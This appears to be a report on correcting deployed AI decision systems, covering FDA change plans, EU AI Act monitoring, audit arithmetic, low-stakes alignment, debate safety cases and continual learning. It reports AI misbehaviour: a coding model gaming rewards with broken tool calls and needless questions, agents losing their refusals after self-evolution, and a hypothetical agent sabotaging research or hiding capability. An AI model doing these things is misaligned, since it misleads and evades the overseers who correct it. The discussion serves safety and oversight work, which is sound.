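American device regulation rests on evaluating a product at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay largely the same. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that manufacturers generally have to apply again when a change requires review, which is awkward for a model that they expect to retrain. In 2019 FDA proposed an alternative, the predetermined change control plan, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022. A plan for an AI device has three parts:

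- the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make
- the methods and pass marks it will use to develop, test and release them
- an assessment of their benefits and risks.

FDA reviews the plan with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new application if it follows the methods in the plan.

FDA gives the example of software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer's plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, as long as the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If the retrained model passes, the manufacturer can release it. If the manufacturer wants to advertise that the model can also predict emergencies before they begin, it needs a new application because the plan didn't cover that use.

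In another example, a manufacturer retrains software that recommends ventilator settings. Its plan allows the retraining, but the manufacturer has to establish the right answers with a different reference standard from the one in the plan, so it also needs a new application. An insurer would have a similar problem if it replaced its investigators with file reviewers between two versions, because a fall in measured errors could come from the change in reviewers.

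The guidance doesn't bind manufacturers. The current version, which FDA issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts. By June 2026 FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI devices, according to the Congressional Research Service, but apparently none that used generative AI. There is therefore little experience of applying these plans to the kind of language model an insurer might use.

FDA asks whether the manufacturer has a plan to monitor real-world performance after release and, if not, why it doesn't need one. It also asks how the manufacturer will track wrong diagnoses that don't count as adverse events, which are the nearest medical equivalent of a wrong rejection that nobody contests. In September 2025, FDA asked for public comment on how to measure real-world performance. Congress has since told FDA to report on whether it needs more legal powers to oversee devices after deployment.

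### The EU AI Act

The main requirements of the EU's AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, assessing creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. The list does not name decisions on private insurance claims, so an insurer's claims system may fall outside these rules even though a benefit agency's falls within them.

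In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements, the first of which had been due to apply that August. The dates that matter here are now as follows:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements start for listed uses, including benefits and credit |
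| 2 August 2028 | Requirements start for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A system already in use when the requirements start is exempt until its design changes significantly, though public authorities must comply by 2030 in any case. A lender could therefore postpone its obligations by leaving an old model unchanged, even if retraining would make it more accurate.

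The Act's recitals equate a significant change with a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider, usually the developer, did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. After such a change, a high-risk system needs a new assessment. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in its original technical documents don't count as substantial. This resembles FDA's approach, except that providers of credit and benefit systems generally assess their own systems. It is less clear how the exception for planned changes would apply to an older system, which never had an initial assessment in which anyone could have planned for retraining.

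The Act also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. The lender that retrained only on the applicants it had accepted had such a loop. But the rule may not apply to a model that stays fixed until engineers retrain it, because a provider could argue that such a model doesn't "continue to learn".

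The Digital Omnibus makes such bias somewhat easier to investigate. Under strict conditions, it lets providers and deployers (the organisations that use a system) process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct serious biases. This could help with the checks by group, which require knowing who belongs to which group.

The European Commission's *Article 72* requires the provider of a high-risk system to actively collect and analyse data on the system's performance once it is in use. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 72*, a law firm's copy of the provision, adds that monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and must let the provider evaluate whether the system still complies. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The amended *Article 72* lets lenders and other financial institutions covered by EU rules on internal governance build this into the monitoring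 they already do.

The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the monitoring duty should have little practical effect before December 2027, even though the Omnibus did not postpone the duty itself.

### Whether the rules require random checks

FDA's guidance and the AI Act's monitoring rule both call for some form of monitoring but leave the method largely to the manufacturer or provider, as the American state laws on AI claim denials mostly do. Neither the guidance nor the rule requires a random sample of decisions.

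The European rule arguably implies random checks for systems that reject people. The Act requires accuracy, the provider must be able to tell whether the system still meets that requirement, and nobody can measure the accuracy of rejections without reviewing some that no one has contested. This reading is reasonable, but a provider could reply that monitoring complaints, successful appeals and drift is proportionate to the risk. The provision does not clearly rule out such a plan, under which the share of a benefit agency's rejections that are wrong could remain unknown for years.

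The provider, often a software vendor, has the main duty to monitor the system, but the agency or lender that deploys it holds the rejected files. Unless their contract requires the deployer to audit a sample of those files and share the labels, the provider will have little evidence about wrong rejections.

The Commission could address both problems in its guidance. The Act originally required it to adopt a binding template for monitoring plans by 2 February 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*. The European Union replaced this with guidance that includes a voluntary template, to give providers more flexibility. Even a voluntary template could include a line for the number of rejections audited at random and the share found to be wrong, which would at least make providers notice if they lacked these figures.

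## Errors that cannot wait for an audit

A random audit finds a fault only after the system has made some wrong decisions, and the errors continue while engineers repair the fault. An insurer can estimate in advance how many people a fault will affect before it is fixed, but some kinds of error are unacceptable even once.

### How many errors occur before the repair

Suppose a fault causes *r* wrong decisions a week, each has a probability *q* of being audited, and the repair takes *L* weeks after reviewers find the first one. On average, 1/*q* wrong decisions occur up to and including the first that reviewers check, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. Another *rL* occur during the repair, so

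wrong decisions before correction ≈ 1/*q* + *rL*

With *q* = 2%, *r* = 20 and *L* = 6, this gives 50 + 120 = 170. The table compares that fault with a rarer one and a more common one.

| Wrong decisions a week | Before the first finding | During the repair | Total | Total with twice the audit probability | Total with half the repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 6 | 56 | 31 | 53 |
| 20 | 50 | 120 | 170 | 145 | 110 |
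| 500 | 50 | 3,000 | 3,050 | 3,025 | 1,550 |

The two terms are equal when *r* = 1/(*qL*), which is about 8 wrong decisions a week here. For rarer faults, most of the harm happens before anyone notices, so more auditing helps most. A fault that affects one person a week takes nearly a year to find. For more common faults, most of the harm happens during the repair. If staff take over the affected claims within a week of the first finding, the total in the middle row falls from 170 to 70, however long the engineers take to fix the fault.

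The estimate assumes that the fault causes errors at a steady rate, that the program selects each decision independently, and that *L* includes the time reviewers need to label a case. It also assumes, optimistically, that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they check and that one finding is enough to recognise the fault. If reviewers catch only a fraction *s* of the errors they check and need *m* findings to recognise the fault, the first term becomes *m* / (*qs*). With *s* = 60% and *m* = 5, the total rises from 170 to 537.

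Luck matters too. About one time in twenty, some 150 wrong decisions would occur before the first audited one, instead of 50.

More auditing and faster repairs can't reduce the total to zero. Even if reviewers checked every decision just after it took effect and engineers repaired faults instantly, the formula would still give 1/1 + 0 = 1. One error is tolerable when it concerns a physiotherapy bill, which the insurer can pay late with interest, but not when a patient dies waiting for an operation the system refused.

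### The low-stakes setting

In 2021, Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems behave as intended), described a low-stakes setting in which errors can wait for an audit. People in this setting care very little about any small number of decisions, but they do care about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain.

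In the formal definition of low stakes, *ρ* (rho) is the most that any single decision can change the outcome, and *k* is the delay, counted in decisions, before training can take a decision into account. The product *ρk* is the most damage the system can do before retraining, and the stakes are low if that product is small compared with everything at stake.

Suppose the insurer decides 100,000 claims a month and takes two months to retrain, so *k* is 200,000. If no wrong decision can cost more than $500, *ρk* is $100 million. Even if every decision in those two months is wrong, the insurer loses less than 2% of the $6 billion at stake over ten years. But *ρ* is a maximum, so one rare type of claim can change the result. If wrongly rejecting such a claim could lead to a death, and the insurer counted that as a loss of $5 million, *ρk* would be $1 trillion. The setting would then no longer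 be low-stakes, even though the average claim would be the same as before.

Christiano argues that when stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate every difficult case. If the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but it adapts as the developers keep training it on the cases that actually arise. Because a few bad decisions do little harm, the total harm while it adapts is small. Drift is then no longer a separate problem, and the main remaining task is to choose a good training objective, which for claims means correct labels.

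The mathematical goal is to keep the total loss after *T* decisions, compared with a well-aligned model, within a constant multiple of

*ρk*√*T*

If the number of decisions grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians have proved limits of this kind for "convex" training problems, in which training can't get stuck at a solution that is worse than the best one. Neural networks don't meet that condition, but Christiano expects them to behave similarly, partly because any difficulty in finding the best model should hold back aligned and misaligned models alike. He acknowledges that this is not a proof.

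He also says that the assumption excludes catastrophes. It requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people, but many of the worst scenarios in AI safety involve something that abrupt and irreversible. He doesn't think low stakes make a system safe either, because conditions could deteriorate through thousands of small changes if people didn't understand any of them.

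### Where continued training fails

Irreversible acts are the clearest example of errors that cannot wait for an audit. Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls the difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers can train and test a system where a bad choice does limited damage. They then have to rely on it to choose well where a bad choice would be catastrophic, and they can't test this without risking the catastrophe.

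Carlsmith doesn't consider this hopeless. People can be confident that a close friend wouldn't kill them, even if the friend has never had the chance, and engineers landed astronauts on the Moon at the first attempt. It is also enough for the system to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. But more capable systems can do serious damage in more situations, which leaves fewer in which to test them safely.

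Wrong labels are a problem even when every decision is small. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), AI agents improved by storing lessons from feedback on their earlier work. That feedback was always correct in the experiments, but the paper acknowledges that in real use it can arrive "late, missing, or wrong".

Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes how the company retrains its programming model about every five hours, using rewards based on users' reactions. daily.dev's *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a summary of Cursor's account, reports that users kept 2.28% more of the model's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. However, the model learned to avoid low rewards by making broken requests to its software tools, and to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

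Faster retraining corrects errors sooner only if the feedback measures the right thing. Suppose an insurer counted every rejection without an appeal as a success. Retraining every five hours would quickly teach the system to reject the people least likely to appeal, and the insurer's recorded success rate would rise with each retraining.

A system may also behave differently in use than it did in training, perhaps because a situation is new or because the model can recognise tests. Audits and retraining can deal with this if it affects many small decisions, but not if it affects one decision with enormous consequences. A 2% audit has a 98% chance of missing that decision, and even if the audit selected it, the harm would be done before a reviewer saw it.

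### Safety plans that rely on later correction

Some plans for much more capable AI systems depend on low stakes. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) uses Christiano's definition of low stakes. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This one concerns a future AI agent that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage that research, for example by faking results.

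The developers would train this agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and training rewards the winner. A model that imitates human judges would decide who won. The safety case then makes four claims:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate.
2. An agent that is good at the debate gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. During use, continued training keeps the error rate below a limit *ε* (epsilon).
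4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause unacceptable harm.

To support the third claim, the developers would use debates to evaluate everything the agent does, and would retrain it at short intervals. To support the fourth, they would run the agent in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, after which it would send back a research paper. They would then reset the datacentre, and would use the paper only if it passed every debate in a further series.

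To illustrate the fourth claim with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in each run, the error rate is 0.1%, and effective sabotage needs at least ten bad actions. A run then contains one bad action on average. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in nine million. But if errors cluster, the same average could mean ten bad actions in one run out of ten. This is why the resets matter, since they are meant to stop errors in one run from building on those in another.

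Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is "not strong with current techniques". One gap is that nobody yet knows how to establish that a model isn't holding back during training. They also note that continued training could make the agent more capable, so that it would need fewer bad actions to do harm.

The third and fourth claims both fail when the stakes are high, because a few errors are enough to cause unacceptable harm and retraining comes too late to prevent it. Buhl and colleagues hope to recover part of the argument by evaluating several possible actions before the agent carries one out, which would help because the check would come before the harm.

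Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes a less theoretical plan for early systems with roughly human-level abilities. Developers would train a model and audit it in many ways. If they found a warning sign, they would look for its cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and try again. They would keep monitoring the model after release and restart the process if serious warning signs appeared.

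The plan's main premise is that if a model is misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique can reveal this before the harm occurs, though perhaps only after release. In support, Anthropic reported in 2025 that it had seen essentially no naturally occurring case of misalignment that thorough testing before release clearly couldn't have caught. This is some evidence, but it covers only cases that somebody noticed, much as an insurer's known errors exclude wrongful rejections that nobody contests.

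The plan also needs checks that fail for different reasons. Suppose six checks each catch 70% of dangerous models. If they fail independently, only 0.07% of those models get past all six, but if they share the same blind spot, 30% do. Repeatedly retraining a model until it passes also weakens the checks, because developers may be selecting for a model that the checks can't catch. Anthropic thinks that thousands of rounds of retraining might be safe with a full set of excellent checks, but that a handful could be too many with only two or three checks. It expects the approach to become less reliable once models reason much better than people.

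Engineers in older safety-critical industries would want more than this. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the decision to release a system. They argue that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights are only part of the evidence. The debate proposal partly meets this objection, since its central evidence is about how developers train the agent. In its plan, Anthropic largely gives up on explaining how development makes a system safe, because it doubts that anyone will be able to do so in time.

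### Systems that keep learning

Continual learning means that a system keeps changing as it is used. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels. A system may adapt within one conversation, store information for later ones, or change its own parameters. The first two are already common, and the third is still mostly a subject of research.

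Pacchiardi and colleagues object to one-time tests because the results describe the released version, while users soon have a different one. Monitors tuned to the released version also go out of date. They may raise alarms about things the system has learned to do properly and miss new ways it goes wrong. Ideally, developers would retest the system after every change, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible if the system changes often and differently for each user. If an insurer's 200 claims handlers each had an assistant that learned from their corrections every day, the insurer would have 4,000 versions to test in a month of 20 working days.

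Experiments suggest that ordinary use can weaken a system's safeguards. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) tested a programming agent before and after it built up a memory of strategies from earlier tasks. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and attempts to get harmful code from it succeeded 20.6% of the time, up from 0.6%. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents in a simulated household learned only from harmless tasks. They still became less safe early on, and none returned to its original level of safety. Neither experiment measured anything like the accuracy of claims decisions, but both found a change that a test before release would have missed.

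The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of this happening without an attack. A programming assistant refuses some requests, and most of the users who object turn out to have good reasons. If it learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses less often, including when it should refuse.

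Keeping a system fixed does not guarantee safety either. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of continual learning, argues that fixed systems get worse as the world changes, or else need people to intervene, which has its own risks. After the insurer began to cover hearing tests, for example, a fixed system would have kept rejecting them.

A middle course is to let the system learn only in controlled steps. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots, recommends updating a model offline and putting each new version through release tests like those described earlier. Testing delays repairs, so a fault that causes 20 wrong decisions a week would cause 40 more during two extra weeks of tests. The delay is worthwhile if the tests stop a version like the faulty one considered earlier, which would wrongly reject 27,000 people in a month.

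Continued training can be worth doing even though there is reason not to rely on old tests afterwards. It can keep a system's average performance high while its behaviour in rare, dangerous situations gets worse, and ordinary cases may never reveal the change. For low-stakes decisions, an insurer can replace the old test result with a random audit of current decisions. But that audit measures an average. If it covers 400 decisions by 200 different assistants, it includes about two from each, far too few to identify an assistant that has gone wrong.

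Subramani, Arike and colleagues suggest in *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents* that frequent audits during use would help with this but might be prohibitively expensive. They also consider current models very weak continual learners, so developers still have some time to prepare. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposes limits on how far a system may move from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting if it goes further. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest mechanisms that pause or reverse the learning. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, would give every approval an expiry date and conditions that end it early. These are mostly proposals, with little evidence yet of how well they work.

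### Errors to prevent instead

An insurer shouldn't rely on audits for errors it can't undo, or errors that damage its ability to find and correct others. It can instead require approval before the system acts, or remove the system's power to act at all.

| Error | Why later correction fails | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing an urgent operation | The patient may die or get much worse | The system may approve the operation, but only a doctor may refuse it |
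| Sending a very large payment to the wrong account | The money may be impossible to recover | The payment waits until a second person approves it |
| Revealing medical records | Nobody can make them private again | The system can open only the file it is deciding and can't send it elsewhere |
| Deleting claim files | Reviewers can no longer establish the right answer | The system has no power to delete |
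| Changing audit labels or training data | Later audits and retraining would use false answers | The system has no access to either |

Approving every decision in advance takes a lot of time. At half an hour each, checking all 11,700 monthly rejections in the worked example would take 5,850 hours. If 300 of them involve urgent treatment, checking only those would take 150 hours.

The doctor who approves rejections can make mistakes too. Suppose 60 of the 300 urgent rejections are wrong and the doctor, who sees the system's verdict first, catches 60% of them. The other 24 patients still go without treatment. It is safer for the doctor to decide these cases without seeing the verdict. Where a decision can't wait for a doctor, the insurer can approve the treatment and settle payment afterwards. Some of these approvals will be wrong, but the only harm is that the insurer pays for treatment the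 policy doesn't cover.

*R-BED* recommends that when the consequences are high, the person who approves a system should not be the one who evaluated it or the one who runs the business that uses it. An insurer could apply the same rule to any change in the list of decisions its system may make alone.

Limits on a system's powers can also turn a high-stakes decision into a low-stakes one. Suppose the system can pay claims of up to $10,000 without approval. If a fault causes 170 wrong payments before it is fixed, they cost at most $1.7 million. Without the limit, one wrong payment could cost more than that. The insurer can also limit the number of decisions, for example by having staff take over a type of claim if the system rejects more than 50 in a day. This limit works even before a reviewer has found an error. The offline datacentre in the debate proposal similarly restricts what the agent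 can do between checks.

These limits should be in separate software that the model can't change. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of robots that keep learning after release, found no current system that protects safety-critical skills from damage by other updates. A model that has learned not to approve large payments might start approving them after the next retraining, but a separate payment program with a $10,000 limit will still reject anything above that amount.

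The limits also delay payment to people with valid claims. If 2,000 such claims a month exceed $10,000, each has to wait for a member of staff, and some claimants may need the money urgently. The insurer should record how long these claims wait and how often staff change the system's recommendation, so that it can tell whether the limit is too low.
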